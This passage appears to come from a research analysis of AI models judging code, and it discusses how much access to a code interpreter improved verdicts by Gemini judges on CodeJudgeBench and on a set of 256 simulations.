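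On CodeJudgeBench, the interpreter hurt the weaker judge, which used it badly, much more than the stronger one. Gemini corrected about as many verdicts with it as it spoiled. A model may gain more from an interpreter as it learns to use one, then less as it gets better at judging code by reading it. This pattern is plausible but inferred from separate results, because no experiment in the table follows one task through both stages.

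Gemini 3.7 Flash is the most recent judge in the table, but it belongs to Google's smaller and cheaper Flash line, so its result is weak evidence about how much the strongest models of late 2026 would gain. It also judged code so well without running it that execution could have added at most seven points. It gained 1.9 points, which removed about a quarter of its errors and could matter a great deal to someone who needs very few wrong verdicts.

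The gain could also grow again when the programs are harder to judge, as those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro were on CodeJudgeBench. A judge makes more errors on harder programs, so an interpreter has more to correct, provided that running the code can reveal those errors.

Gemini 3.7 Flash still misjudged about 13 of the 256 simulations when it could run code. With high thinking, it used an average of only 2.4 of its six permitted actions. In one of Berman and colleagues' examples, its diagnostics missed physically inconsistent behavior. More runs would help in such a case only if the model also checked a different quantity.
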